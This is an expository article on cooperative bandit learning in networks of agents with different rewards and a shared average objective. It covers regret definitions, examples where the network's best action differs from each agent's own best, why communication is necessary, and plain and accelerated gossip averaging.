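# Cooperative bandit learning across a network of agents with different rewards and a shared objective

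## What are the agents trying to learn, and how is failure measured?

Cooperative bandit learning, a branch of machine learning theory, studies groups of agents that repeatedly choose among options of unknown value and share what they learn. In the variant with different rewards and a shared objective, the same option gives each agent a different reward, but the group judges each option by its average reward across all agents. An agent's own rewards therefore provide only part of the information needed to judge an option, so the agents have to communicate. Each agent can usually exchange messages only with its neighbours in a network.

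*Collaborative Multi-agent Stochastic Linear Bandits* (Moradipari, Ghavamzadeh and Alizadeh, 2022) gives the example of a fashion brand that works with N influencers in different places and wants to choose one product for the whole network. Nobody knows in advance how much each audience will like each product. Each influencer promotes a product and sees how their own followers react, for instance by the number of likes. Connected influencers can also see each other's scores. An influencer who considered only their own followers' reactions would learn what those followers want, which may not be the best product for the whole network.

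Other applications have the same structure. *Federated Bandit* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) describes hospitals that test the same treatments on different patient populations. *Federated Multi-Armed Bandits* (Shi and Shen, 2021) describes a mobile base station that must pick one radio channel for its whole coverage area, although each phone can only sense whether a channel is free at its own location.

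### Bandits and the confidence-bound rule

The bandit problem is named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". In each of T rounds, a learner pulls one of K arms and receives a random reward, but does not see what the other arms would have given. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) traces the problem to Thompson's work on clinical trials and its modern form to Robbins. Slivkins's *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) dates Thompson's work to 1933.

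The learner has to balance exploration, trying arms to learn about their rewards, with exploitation, pulling the arm that has given the best rewards so far. If it explores too little, a few unlucky draws from the best arm can leave it stuck on a mediocre one, while exploring too much wastes rounds on clearly bad arms.

The upper-confidence-bound rule (UCB) handles this with one score per arm. The idea goes back to Lai and Robbins, and Auer and colleagues produced the version in common use, UCB1. After t rounds, an arm with n pulls has the score

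average reward so far + √(2 log t / n),

and the learner pulls the arm with the highest score. The added term is the confidence radius. It is large for arms with few pulls. Suppose that after 1,000 rounds one arm has averaged 0.60 over 500 pulls and another 0.50 over 50 pulls. Their scores are about 0.77 and 1.03, so the learner pulls the second arm, even though its average is lower, because its true value might still be higher.

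The standard measure of failure is regret, the reward a learner loses over T rounds compared with always playing the best arm. Regret is calculated from expected rewards, so luck in the draws does not count. An arm's gap Δ is the best arm's expected reward minus that arm's expected reward, and each pull of the arm adds Δ to the regret.

A rough calculation shows how UCB1 keeps total regret small. As long as the true values lie within the confidence intervals, a bad arm can have the top score only while twice its radius exceeds its gap Δ, which stops being true after about 8 log T / Δ² pulls. Each pull adds Δ to the regret, so the arm contributes about 8 log T / Δ in total. Because this grows only logarithmically in T, the average loss per round goes to zero. This literature counts regret that grows in proportion to T as failure, since the average loss per round then never shrinks. Lai and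 Robbins also proved that no sensible algorithm can do better than logarithmic growth in the long run.

The log T / Δ bound becomes useless when the gap Δ is close to zero, so many papers also prove worst-case bounds that hold for any gaps. For a single learner, the best possible worst-case bound is of order √(KT), as Wang, Hu and colleagues (2019) note in *Distributed Bandit Learning*.

### Local and global parameters

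With N agents, each arm has N expected rewards instead of one. For K separate arms, agent i's local parameter θ_i is simply the list of its K expected rewards. For linear rewards, an action is a vector x of d features (for a product, say, its price, colour and cut), and agent i observes

r_i = ⟨x, θ_i⟩ + noise.

The product ⟨x, θ_i⟩ is the sum of the features, each multiplied by the weight that agent i's audience gives it. The noise has mean zero. K separate arms are the special case in which each x has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

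The linear form lets the learner use the reward from one action to estimate the rewards of related actions. Moradipari and colleagues give the example of rock and metal, which are related genres, so a reaction to one is informative about the other. The linear form also allows infinitely many actions, since the learner estimates d weights instead of a separate value for each action. The confidence interval becomes a region around the estimated vector, and the UCB rule selects the action with the highest value under any vector in that region.

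The global parameter is the average of the local ones:

μ = (1/N) Σ θ_i.

The global optimum x* is the action that maximises ⟨x, μ⟩, while agent i's local optimum maximises ⟨x, θ_i⟩. For example, suppose two influencers are choosing among three products. The first influencer's followers value a coat at 0.9, boots at 0.1 and a scarf at 0.6, while the second's value them at 0.1, 0.9 and 0.6 respectively. The coat and the boots are the local optima, each with an average value of 0.5. The scarf is the global optimum, with an average of 0.6, but neither influencer would pick it from their own data alone.

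Authors interpret the average differently. Moradipari and colleagues treat it as a measure of welfare, because each audience really does have its own taste and the brand weighs all audiences equally. Zhu and colleagues treat it as the truth behind biased observations, and assume that the biases cancel in the average. Their hospitals all want to know how well a treatment works, but each one's patients, equipment and staff distort what it sees. Shi and Shen likewise call what a client sees an observation rather than a reward. The mathematics is the same under both interpretations, but the choice matters in applications. A hospital that follows its local optimum is making a mistake under Zhu and colleagues' interpretation, whereas an influencer who does so under Moradipari and colleagues' interpretation serves their followers well but harms the network's objective.

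### The majority-vote paper of 2017

*Multi-Armed Bandits in Multi-Agent Networks* (Shahrampour, Rakhlin and Jadbabaie, 2017) sets out the K-armed form of the problem. Its example is a social network whose users rate several brands differently and must agree on one. Every agent plays the same arm in every round, and a vote decides which. Zhu and colleagues later described their own work as the first on different rewards in decentralised bandits. Agents' rewards also differ in the 2017 paper, but Zhu and colleagues let each agent act separately.

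The algorithm is a distributed version of UCB1. Each agent keeps a running total for every arm. In each round it replaces that total by a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' totals and adds its own latest reward. Dividing by n, the number of times the network has played the arm, gives an estimate of the arm's average reward across all agents. To this the agent adds the radius

√(2 log t · (1/(Nn) + 2c/n²))

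and votes for the arm with the highest sum. The network then plays the arm with the most votes, which need not be more than half, and each agent sees its own reward from it.

The term 1/(Nn) replaces UCB1's 1/n because an average over N agents is less noisy than one agent's reward. The term 2c/n² allows for information that has not yet travelled across the network. The constant c must be at least 2/ρ + log N / log(1/(1 − ρ)), where ρ, the spectral gap, lies between 0 and 1 and is small when information spreads slowly. On a complete network, where each agent hears all agents with equal weight, ρ is 1 and c can be 2. On a ring, c grows roughly as N² log N.

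Agents can compute the estimates by exchanging messages only with their neighbours, but the vote requires a network-wide count, and the paper gives no local procedure for it. Landgren, Srivastava and Leonard (2020), in *Distributed Cooperative Decision Making in Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits*, identify this group decision as the feature that distinguishes that paper from other multi-agent bandit work, where each agent decides for itself. Voting also requires a finite list of arms. To allow infinitely many actions, Moradipari and colleagues replaced the vote with a coordinator that picks one agent at random to propose the action for everyone.

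Shahrampour and colleagues prove that each inferior arm k adds at most

4 × max{12 log T / (NΔ_k), Nc}

to the regret, plus terms that do not grow with T. They draw attention to the first entry in the braces, which is the single-learner rate divided by the number of agents. It becomes the larger entry only when T is enormous compared with N. In one of their simulations 64 agents form a complete network and play four arms for 4,000 rounds, and the gap between the best arm and the runner-up is about 0.28. For the runner-up the first entry is then about 5.5 and the second is 128. The first would overtake the second after something like 10⁸³ rounds. So the theorem establishes an N-fold saving only in the very long run. The evidence for a benefit at realistic horizons is the simulation, in which regret did fall as the network grew from 4 to 8 to 64 agents.

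The simulated rewards are also kinder than the problem allows. The authors split the agents into two groups with these expected rewards:

| | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 | Arm 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.0149 | 0.7161 | 0.7944 | 0.6749 |
| Group 2 | 0.5144 | 0.5108 | 0.9955 | 0.4778 |
| Network average | 0.2646 | 0.6135 | 0.8950 | 0.5764 |

The experiments show how network size and connectivity affect the speed of learning. But because arm 3 is best for every agent as well as for the network, they do not test the case that motivates the paper, in which agents following their own data would settle on the wrong arm.

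### Three versions of regret

When the whole network plays one common action x_t in round t, regret is

R(T) = Σ_t ⟨x* − x_t, μ⟩.

Shahrampour and colleagues use this version for separate arms, and Moradipari and colleagues use it for linear rewards. They count the loss in each round once, regardless of the number of agents.

In most later work agent i chooses its own action x_{i,t}, and there is a regret for each agent:

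R_i(T) = Σ_t ⟨x* − x_{i,t}, μ⟩.

R_i(T) measures the regret of agent i's own choices, using the global parameter μ rather than θ_i. Zhu and colleagues require every R_i(T) to become negligible relative to T. Yi and Vojnovic (2023), in *Doubly Adversarial Federated Bandits*, extend the definition to adversarial rewards, which may change arbitrarily from round to round. They compare each agent with the single arm that, in hindsight, had the lowest total loss averaged over the network. Qiu, Zhang and Cesa-Bianchi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for Distributed Adversarial Bandits*, do the same and report the regret of the agent with the highest regret.

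The remaining version adds up the agents' regrets, Σ_i R_i(T). *Distributed Multi-Agent Bandits Over Erdős-Rényi Random Networks* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines both the individual regret and this sum. Shi and Shen also use the sum, but add a fixed penalty each time a client communicates with the server, so their bounds cover communication as well as bad choices.

These definitions can give very different numbers for identical behaviour. Suppose ten agents all play an arm with a gap of 0.5 for 200 rounds and the best arm from then on. The regret of the common action is 100, and so is each agent's own regret, but the sum over agents is 1,000. A reader who compared the 100 with the 1,000 would wrongly conclude that one algorithm was ten times better than the other.

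Published bounds can be misleading to compare for the same reason. The leading term in Shahrampour and colleagues' bound is of order log T / (NΔ), and the first term in Liu and colleagues' is log T / Δ. With ten agents, a gap of 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, these come to about 9 and 92. They are equal once the first is multiplied by N, because the first covers one common action and the second covers all ten agents.

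The same conversion works for agents with identical rewards. Wang and colleagues bound the regret summed over agents, while *Individual Regret in Cooperative Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) bounds each agent's regret. The table below puts five results on one scale, leaving out constants, sums over arms, logarithms attached to square roots, and all terms from the communication network.

| Work | Rewards across agents | What the regret counts | First term as published | Same term summed over N agents |
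|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shahrampour and colleagues | Different | One common action | log T / (NΔ) | log T / Δ |
| Liu and colleagues | Different | All agents, summed | log T / Δ | log T / Δ |
| *Individual Regret in Cooperative Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* | Identical | Each agent | log T / (NΔ) | log T / Δ |
| Wang and colleagues | Identical | All agents, summed | √(NKT) | √(NKT) |
| Qiu and colleagues | Different, adversarial | Worst-off agent | √(KT/N) | At most √(NKT) |

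On a common scale, the table's bounds of each type agree that N agents together lose about as much as a single learner making all NT pulls. The papers differ mostly in the terms left out of the table, which measure the extra loss due to the network. These terms are not always minor. In Liu and colleagues' bound, they also grow with log T and carry a factor of N².

A bound on the worst-off agent's regret is stronger than a bound on total regret that allows the same average per agent. If each of ten agents has regret of at most 100, the total is at most 1,000. But a total of 1,000 does not guarantee that each agent's regret is at most 100, since one agent might have regret of 1,000 and the other nine none.

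In *Decentralized Randomly Distributed Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandit with Heterogeneous Rewards*, Xu and Klabjan (2023) define regret as the gap between the global optimum and the average of the agents' own local expected rewards. This equals the regret of the common action if all agents play the same arm, but it can be negative if they do not. In the example with the coat, the boots and the scarf, if two influencers stuck to their own followers' favourites, each would earn 0.9 per round against a benchmark of 0.6, a regret of −0.3 per round. Measured with the global parameter, each of them loses 0.1 per round. Low regret under this definition is therefore not by itself evidence that the agents have found the global optimum.

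### Related problems with the same vocabulary

Much of the work on "cooperative" or "distributed" bandits assumes homogeneous rewards, meaning that each arm has the same expected reward for every agent. Wang and colleagues study this problem with a central server, and *Decentralized Cooperative Stochastic Bandits* (Martínez-Rubio, Kanade and Rebeschini, 2018) studies it on a network. Each agent's best arm is also the best arm for the whole group, so every agent could find it alone. Communication speeds up learning because the agents pool their samples.

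According to Wang and colleagues, N agents with identical rewards who hardly communicate have a worst-case total regret of order N√(KT), compared with √(NKT) for agents who share information well. For ten agents, that is about three times as much regret. Qiu and colleagues point out that when rewards differ, regret proportional to T is unavoidable without communication, whereas agents with identical losses can each keep their regret to order √T. We therefore cannot assume that an algorithm designed for identical rewards, or its guarantee, will still work when rewards differ.

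In other problems the agents have different rewards, but each tries to find its own best arm. *Near-Optimal Collaborative Learning in Bandits* (Réda, Vakili and Kaufmann, 2022) covers both this goal and the shared objective in one model. Each agent maximises a weighted sum of all agents' expected rewards, with weights known in advance. With N agents, equal weights of 1/N give every agent the same target, the network average. If all the weight is on an agent's own reward, it faces an ordinary bandit problem and does not need the others.

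The word "heterogeneous" is also confusing, because some authors use it for agents that differ in what they can do rather than in their rewards. In *Distributed Bandits with Heterogeneous Agents* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022), each agent can pull only some of the arms, and some agents act more often than others. Each arm has the same expected reward for every agent that can pull it, so those agents can directly use each other's samples of that arm. Each agent looks for the best arm it can pull.

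Limited access also changes what a fair benchmark is, because an agent that cannot reach the best arm loses reward in every round, however well it learns. *Cooperative Bandit Learning in Directed Networks with Arm-Access Constraints* (Makridis and Charalambous, 2026) therefore splits the regret against the global optimum into two parts. The part due to the constraint is the number of rounds, T, times the difference in mean reward between the best arm overall and the best arm the agent can reach, summed over agents. The rest is the regret against each agent's best reachable arm, which their algorithm keeps logarithmic. If an agent's best reachable arm is worse by 0.2, the agent loses 200 over 1,000 rounds even if it always plays that arm. The problem with a shared average has no constraint part, since every agent can play the globally optimal action from the first round and only has to learn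 which one it is.

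## How different can the network's best action be from each agent's own best?

Suppose two agents choose among three arms. Agent 1's expected rewards are (0.9, 0.6, 0) and agent 2's are (0, 0.6, 0.9). The network averages are 0.45, 0.6 and 0.45, so the middle arm is the global optimum, although it is not the best arm for either agent. An agent that plays the middle arm gives up 0.3 of its own reward per round. If it plays its own best arm, its regret, measured with the global parameter, grows by 0.15 per round.

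*Almost Cost-Free Communication in Federated Best Arm Identification* (Reddy, Karthik and Tan, 2022) gives the example of film genres. Audiences in each region have their own favourite, but the industry also wants to know which genre earns most on average across regions. The paper's simplest test has three clients and four arms. Each of the first three arms is worth 0.9 to one client and 0.1 to the other two, an average of 0.37, while the fourth is worth 0.5 to all three clients.

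Reddy and colleagues' algorithm has to identify both the best arm for the whole network and the best arm for each client. A client soon learns that the fourth arm is not its own best, because its best arm is better by 0.4. It still has to keep pulling the fourth arm because the server needs those samples to compare network averages, where the fourth arm leads by only 0.13. In their bounds, the network comparison takes about three times as many pulls per client as the local one, ignoring constants and logarithms.

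### How large the disagreement can be

The global optimum cannot be the worst arm for every agent, because it would then have the lowest average too, but it can be second to last for all of them. Suppose ten agents have eleven arms. Each of the first ten arms is worth 0 to a different agent and 1 to the other nine. The eleventh is worth 0.95 to everyone. Every agent prefers nine other arms to the eleventh, yet the eleventh has the highest average, 0.95, while each of the others averages 0.9.

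In that example each agent gives up only 0.05 at the global optimum, but the loss can be much larger. If there are ten agents and each of the first ten arms is worth 0.9 to a different agent and nothing to the rest, each of those arms has an average reward of 0.09. Another arm worth 0.1 to everyone is then the global optimum, and each agent gives up 0.8 of a possible 0.9. This is close to the largest possible average loss when rewards are never negative. The network can always choose the favourite arm of the agent whose favourite gives the highest reward, so the global optimum is worth at least 1/N of what the agents would earn on average from their own favourites. They therefore give up at most a share 1 − 1/N of that reward on average, or 90% with ten agents.

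An agent can also gain only slightly from choosing an arm that is much worse for the network. Suppose agent 1 values arm A at 0.51 and arm B at 0.50, while nine other agents value A at 0 and B at 1. Agent 1 earns an extra 0.01 per round by playing A instead of B, but A's network average is about 0.90 lower than B's.

### Linear rewards on the unit disc

With linear rewards, the same conflict arises when the agents' parameter vectors point in different directions. Let the actions be all vectors x of length at most 1 in the plane, and let θ₁ = (1, 0) and θ₂ = (0, 1). The global parameter is μ = (0.5, 0.5). The best action for any parameter is the unit vector in its direction, so agent 1's local optimum is (1, 0), agent 2's is (0, 1), and the global optimum is x* ≈ (0.707, 0.707).

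The global optimum x* is worth ⟨x*, μ⟩ = 0.707 to the network, while agent 1's own optimum is worth only 0.5 to the network. Agent 1 earns 1 at its own optimum and 0.707 at x*, so it gives up 0.293 per round at x*, as does agent 2.

For two unit vectors separated by any angle φ, the global optimum lies halfway between them. Its value is cos(φ/2), both for each agent and for the network. Each agent's own optimum has a network value of cos²(φ/2).

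| Angle between θ₁ and θ₂ | Network value of the global optimum | Each agent gives up there | Network value of an agent's own optimum | Regret per round from playing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.966 | 0.034 | 0.933 | 0.033 |
| 60° | 0.866 | 0.134 | 0.750 | 0.116 |
| 90° | 0.707 | 0.293 | 0.500 | 0.207 |
| 120° | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 150° | 0.259 | 0.741 | 0.067 | 0.192 |

The agents' sacrifice grows steadily with the angle, but the regret peaks at 120° and then falls. When the agents' best actions are nearly opposite, no action gives the network much reward on average, so a bad choice loses little. At 180°, μ is zero and every action is equally good on average.

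Each agent's loss can be even larger when there are more agents. If 100 agents have mutually perpendicular unit vectors in 100 dimensions, the globally optimal action gives each agent a reward of 0.1, which is 0.9 less than its own best action would give. *Reward Teaching for Federated Multi-armed Bandits* (Shi, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) calls this mismatch "global-local misalignment" and studies clients who keep maximising their own rewards instead of accepting the loss.

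### Why communication is necessary

Even agents that accept the loss cannot find the global optimum without communicating. A short proof uses two possible worlds, both with θ₁ = (1, 0). In one, θ₂ = (0, 1), and in the other, θ₂ = (0, −1), so the global parameter is (0.5, 0.5) or (0.5, −0.5). The best action is worth 0.707 in both worlds.

Suppose agent 1 plays x = (a, b). Its regret for the round is

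0.707 − (a + b)/2 in the first world, and

0.707 − (a − b)/2 in the second.

The average of the two is 0.707 − a/2. Every action on the disc has a ≤ 1, so this average is at least 0.207 whatever agent 1 plays.

Without messages, agent 1 also cannot adapt to the world it is in. Its reward is *a* plus noise in both worlds, because θ₁ and the noise are the same. Any algorithm, even a randomised one, therefore chooses actions with the same probabilities in both. Over T rounds, agent 1's expected regret averaged over the two worlds is at least 0.207T, so it must be at least that large in at least one world. For 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 2,070.

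More data cannot help, because agent 1's rewards only carry information about θ₁. As agent 1 collects more rewards, its confidence region shrinks around θ₁ rather than μ. The bound would be the same even if agent 1 knew θ₁ exactly from the start, since the proof does not rely on uncertainty about θ₁.

A better algorithm can only change how the loss is divided between the worlds. Agent 1 loses 0.207 per round in each if it always plays (1, 0). If it always plays (0.707, 0.707) instead, it loses nothing in the first world but 0.707 per round in the second, which is a higher average loss.

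A single message removes the problem in this example. Suppose agent 2 plays (0, 1) for 20 rounds and its noise has a standard deviation of 1. The sign of its average reward then identifies the world with an error probability below 1 in 100,000. If agent 2 sends that sign to agent 1, which has been playing (1, 0) meanwhile, agent 1's expected regret over 10,000 rounds drops from about 2,070 to about 4. One bit is enough here only because agent 1 already knows that there are two possibilities. In general, the agents need estimates of all d components of μ and have to keep improving them as they play.

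### Disconnected networks

The argument extends from single agents to groups. A network is disconnected if some agents have no path to the others. Members of a cut-off group can average their own parameters but learn nothing about other agents' parameters. Xu and Klabjan (2025) state in *Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandit Regret Complexity and Optimality* that regret on a disconnected network can be forced to grow linearly in T. An earlier version, *Regret Lower Bounds in Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandit* (2023), contains two proofs.

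The first proof concerns algorithms that learn an isolated client's own best arm. Suppose there are ten clients, one of them isolated. For the other nine, arm 1 has a mean reward of 0.4 and arm 2 a mean reward of 0. For the isolated client, the means are 0 and 0.8. The averages across the network are 0.36 and 0.08, so once the isolated client settles on arm 2, its regret grows by 0.28 per round. This example doesn't rule out every algorithm, since a client that ignored its data and always played arm 1 would have no regret.

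The second proof closes the loophole with a coin toss. Both arms always give the isolated client a reward of 0.5. For every other client, arm 2 always gives 0.5, and arm 1 gives either 1 in every round or 0 in every round, depending on a toss made before the first round. With ten clients, the better arm's average reward across clients is 0.45 higher. The isolated client can only guess which arm is better, so its expected regret is 0.225 per round. (The printed proof gives a smaller gap, but regret still grows linearly.) Because this client gets the same reward from both arms, missing information can cause linear regret even without a conflict between local and global optima.

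Both proofs measure regret with the global parameter, but the paper's formal definition uses each client's own expected reward. Under that definition, regret in the first example could be negative, as it was for the influencers with the coat and the boots.

Liu and colleagues cite the linear bound, which applies when parts of the network are permanently disconnected, as the reason their model needs a connected base graph (the fixed set of links that can ever be active). Each link is active only in some rounds, at random, so the network may well be disconnected in any given round. Their algorithm still achieves logarithmic regret because information eventually gets through.

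Agents with identical rewards do not face this barrier, because even an agent that does not communicate can achieve the √T regret that Qiu and colleagues report for adversarial losses. For stochastic rewards, *Decentralized Upper Confidence Bound Algorithms for Homogeneous Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) gives the usual single-learner regret bound for an isolated agent. Each additional neighbour lowers the bound, which falls to order log T / N when all agents are linked.

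### When different rewards do no harm

If one arm is best for every agent, it also has the highest average reward across the network, however much the agents differ in other ways. This is the case in Liu and colleagues' synthetic experiment. They draw a number q_i between 0 and 1 for each agent and set that agent's expected rewards for five arms to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 times q_i. The rewards differ in scale, but every agent ranks the arms in the same order. The experiment, like the simulation by Shahrampour and colleagues, therefore does not test whether agents can find the network's best arm when it differs from their own.

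Communication can still matter a great deal in such cases, because the other agents' data can save an agent with weak preferences from a long search. An agent with q_i = 0.02, for example, has a gap of only 0.005 between its two best arms. By the rough calculation for UCB1, it would need almost three million pulls to tell them apart, and the experiment lasts 10,000 rounds. If the q_i average 0.5, the network-wide gap is about 0.125, which is far easier to detect.

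Small differences between agents' rewards do limited harm, even if the agents' best arms differ. If an agent's expected reward for every arm is within ε of the network average for that arm, it can overrate its own best arm by at most ε and underrate the network's best arm by at most ε. Playing its own best arm therefore adds at most 2ε of regret per round. With ε = 0.01, this is at most 200 over 10,000 rounds. The regret may still grow linearly, but that might be acceptable in a short-lived system.

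Agents' preferences can also change over time in ways that cancel out across the network. *Adapting to Decision-Relevant Non-Stationarity in Decentralized Heterogeneous Bandits* (Peng, 2026) considers two agents whose preferences move in opposite directions. For instance, agent 1 might value two arms at 0.8 and 0.2 while agent 2 values them at 0.3 and 0.7, with the agents swapping values every hundred rounds. The averages stay at 0.55 and 0.45, so the network should never switch arms, but an agent following its own rewards would switch at every swap.

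Peng's algorithm periodically collects fresh samples of the arms from all agents, weights each agent equally, and changes the common choice only if another arm now has a higher average. The regret bound has no term that grows with the number of local changes, as long as changes in the network's best arm are far enough apart. Peng also constructs a case where the best common arm never changes, but algorithms that must restart after local changes still incur regret proportional to the number of those changes.

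Agents cannot tell from their own rewards whether they are in one of these harmless cases. In the opening example, agent 1 observes means of (0.9, 0.6, 0) whether agent 2 has the same means or the same values in reverse order. If the means are the same, the first arm is the global optimum and playing the middle arm loses 0.3 reward per round. If they are reversed, the middle arm is the global optimum and playing the first loses 0.15. Any fixed rule for agent 1 therefore loses reward in at least one case. An agent could rule out misalignment if it knew ε and saw its best arm leading by more than 2ε, but it cannot estimate ε without information about the others.

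Agents that can communicate can check whether they agree by each reporting only its own best arm. If they all report the same arm, and each has identified its best arm correctly, that arm is the global optimum. If they report different arms, the reports are not enough to identify the global optimum. In the opening example, the agents would report the first and third arms, so a vote between those two could not select the middle one. The agents have to exchange estimated values, including those of arms that none of them would choose.

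Agents do not always need everyone's values to identify the network's best arm. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, one agent out of 100 can change the difference between two arms' averages by at most 0.01, so it cannot overturn a larger lead. When many agents are missing, the difference can be much more uncertain. Shi and Shen point out that when a server samples only some clients, the best arm for those clients may not be the best for the whole network, even if their values are known exactly.

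## How do agents compute a network average by talking only to neighbours?

To find the network average by gossip, each agent keeps one number per arm (or one vector, for linear rewards) and repeatedly mixes it with its neighbours' numbers. The size of each message doesn't depend on the number of agents, N. Agents could also find the average by forwarding every estimate to everyone, but each agent would then have to store and pass on N values for every arm.

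Suppose four agents are influencers arranged in a line, and each talks only to the agents next to it. Their followers value a scarf at 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0, so the network average is 0.45. Each agent starts with its own followers' value. In every round, it subtracts its number from each neighbour's and adds a third of each difference to its own. Agent 1's new number is therefore two thirds of its old one plus a third of agent 2's, while agent 2's new number is the average of the old numbers of agents 1, 2 and 3.

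| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.000 | 0.450 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.350 |
| 2 | 0.733 | 0.567 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.283 |
| 3 | 0.678 | 0.544 | 0.356 | 0.222 | 0.228 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.471 | 0.429 | 0.400 | 0.050 |
| 20 | 0.456 | 0.452 | 0.448 | 0.444 | 0.006 |

Agents 1 and 4 never exchange a message, yet both approach 0.45. The four numbers add up to 1.8 in every round, apart from rounding.

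### Choosing the weights

If x is the list of the agents' numbers, one round of gossip replaces x with Wx. The entry W_ij of the gossip matrix W is the weight that agent i gives to agent j's number, and it is zero unless i and j are neighbours or the same agent. W must be doubly stochastic, meaning that its entries are non-negative and every row and column sums to one. Once all the agents hold the same number, further rounds don't change it, because the rows sum to one. The network total also stays fixed because the columns sum to one, so the only number the agents can all agree on is the average of their starting numbers.

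If each agent takes the plain average of its own value and its neighbours' values, the column condition fails whenever some agents have more neighbours than others. In a star network, for example, three agents talk only to a central one. The central agent's starting value then has a weight of 0.4 in the final value, and the others have 0.2 each. If the central agent values arm A at 1 and the others value it at 0, everyone settles on 0.4 for arm A, although the true average is 0.25. If arm B is worth 0.3 to everyone, all four agents wrongly rank arm A above arm B.

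*Design and Analysis of Distributed Averaging with Quantized Communication* (2014) gives the full condition for reaching the network average. W must be doubly stochastic, and all its eigenvalues except a single 1 must be smaller than 1 in absolute value. Double stochasticity alone is not enough, because two agents that give all their weight to each other swap numbers forever.

The agents can meet this condition using only their degrees, where an agent's degree is its number of neighbours. In the experiments in *Decentralized Cooperative Stochastic Bandits*, Martínez-Rubio and colleagues put a weight of 1/(d_max + 1) on every link, where d_max is the largest degree in the network, and each agent gives the remaining weight to its own value. On the line and on any cycle, d_max is 2, which gives the weights of 1/3. This rule requires every agent to know d_max. Olshevsky (2014), in *Linear Time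 Average Consensus on Fixed Graphs*, avoids this requirement by giving the link between agents i and j a weight of 1/(2 max(d_i, d_j)), so neighbours only have to tell each other their degrees. The factor of 2 ensures that each agent gives its own value a weight of at least 1/2, which prevents agents from swapping values endlessly.

### Why the error shrinks by |λ₂| a round

When W is symmetric, any list of starting numbers is the sum of their average and N − 1 patterns of disagreement, each a multiple of an eigenvector of W. Each round multiplies a pattern by its eigenvalue λ, so after t rounds the pattern has shrunk to |λ|^t of its original size. The pattern that shrinks most slowly is the one whose eigenvalue, λ₂, is the second largest in absolute value.

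On the line of four, the eigenvalues are 1, 0.805, 0.333 and −0.138. The error pattern that shrinks most slowly slopes from one end of the line to the other, with values in proportion to 1, 0.41, −0.41 and −1. By round 10 the errors in the table (0.050, 0.021, −0.021 and −0.050) have almost exactly this shape, and each later round multiplies them by 0.805.

Plain gossip therefore needs a number of rounds proportional to 1/log(1/|λ₂|), which is close to 1/ρ when the spectral gap ρ = 1 − |λ₂| is small. In *Dual Averaging for Distributed Optimization*, Duchi, Agarwal and Wainwright (2010) worked out how the number of rounds depends on the network's shape in a related optimisation problem. It grows like N² on a cycle or a line and like N on a square grid. It stays bounded on an expander, a network with few links per agent but no bottlenecks.

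### Accelerated gossip

In plain gossip, each agent discards its earlier numbers, which contain useful information. Agents that keep them can combine the results of rounds 0 to q in any proportions. The result is p(W)x, where p is a polynomial of degree at most q, and p(1) must equal 1 to preserve the average. Each pattern of disagreement is then multiplied by p(λ) instead of λ^q. The best polynomial is therefore the one with p(1) = 1 whose maximum absolute value is smallest between −|λ₂| and |λ₂|, the interval containing every eigenvalue except 1.

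The solution comes from the Chebyshev polynomials, which start with T₀(x) = 1 and T₁(x) = x and continue with

T_{r+1}(x) = 2x T_r(x) − T_{r−1}(x).

Between −1 and 1 they never exceed 1 in size, and outside that interval they grow faster than any other polynomial of the same degree with this property. Rescaling gives

p(λ) = T_q(λ/|λ₂|) / T_q(1/|λ₂|).

For every disagreement pattern the numerator is at most 1 in size, so after q rounds no pattern exceeds 1/T_q(1/|λ₂|) of its original size. Martínez-Rubio and colleagues bound this fraction by

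2 exp(−q √(2 log(1/|λ₂|))).

They require it to be at most ε/N. Each agent's final number is then a weighted sum of all the starting values, with every weight within ε/N of the correct 1/N, so if no starting value exceeds 1 in size, no agent's error exceeds ε. Solving for q gives the number of rounds:

q = ⌈log(2N/ε) / √(2 log(1/|λ₂|))⌉.

For small gaps this grows like 1/√ρ, whereas the corresponding count for plain gossip, ⌈log(N/ε) / log(1/|λ₂|)⌉, grows like 1/ρ.

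The agents never have to handle the polynomial itself, because the Chebyshev recursion becomes an update that uses only the last two numbers:

y_{r+1} = a_r W y_r + (1 − a_r) y_{r−1}, with a_r = 2w_r / (|λ₂| w_{r+1}).

Here y₀ is the list of starting values, y₁ = Wy₀ is the result of one ordinary round, and each agent can compute w_r = T_r(1/|λ₂|) alone. The two coefficients sum to one, so the network total still never changes. On the line of four, a₁ is about 1.48. In round 2, agent 1 multiplies the plain gossip value of 0.733 by 1.48 and subtracts 0.48 times its starting value of 0.9, which gives 0.654, much closer to 0.45. After five rounds the largest error is 0.028, while plain gossip takes 13 rounds to reach that level.

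The update pushes each number further in the direction it was already moving. Olshevsky, whose method adds a similar momentum term, writes that he knows of no intuitive explanation for why this speeds up averaging, although several proofs show that it does.

Longer networks benefit far more. On a cycle of 50 agents with weights of 1/3,

|λ₂| = (1 + 2 cos(2π/50))/3 ≈ 0.9947.

For ε = 1, the formula gives log(100)/0.1027 ≈ 44.9, which rounds up to 45 rounds, while plain gossip takes 743. For ε = 0.01, the counts are 90 and 1,616. The table below compares four networks at ε = 1, using weights of 1/5 on the grid. The distance column gives the number of links between the two agents furthest apart.

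| Network | λ₂ in absolute value | Longest distance | Rounds of plain gossip | Rounds of accelerated gossip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle of 50 agents | 0.9947 | 25 | 743 | 45 |
| Cycle of 100 agents | 0.9987 | 50 | 3,499 | 104 |
| 10 × 10 grid | 0.9804 | 18 | 233 | 27 |
| Complete network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In a complete network with equal weights of 1/N, every agent computes the exact average after a single exchange. The agents use one round of the plain update because the accelerated update would divide by |λ₂| = 0.

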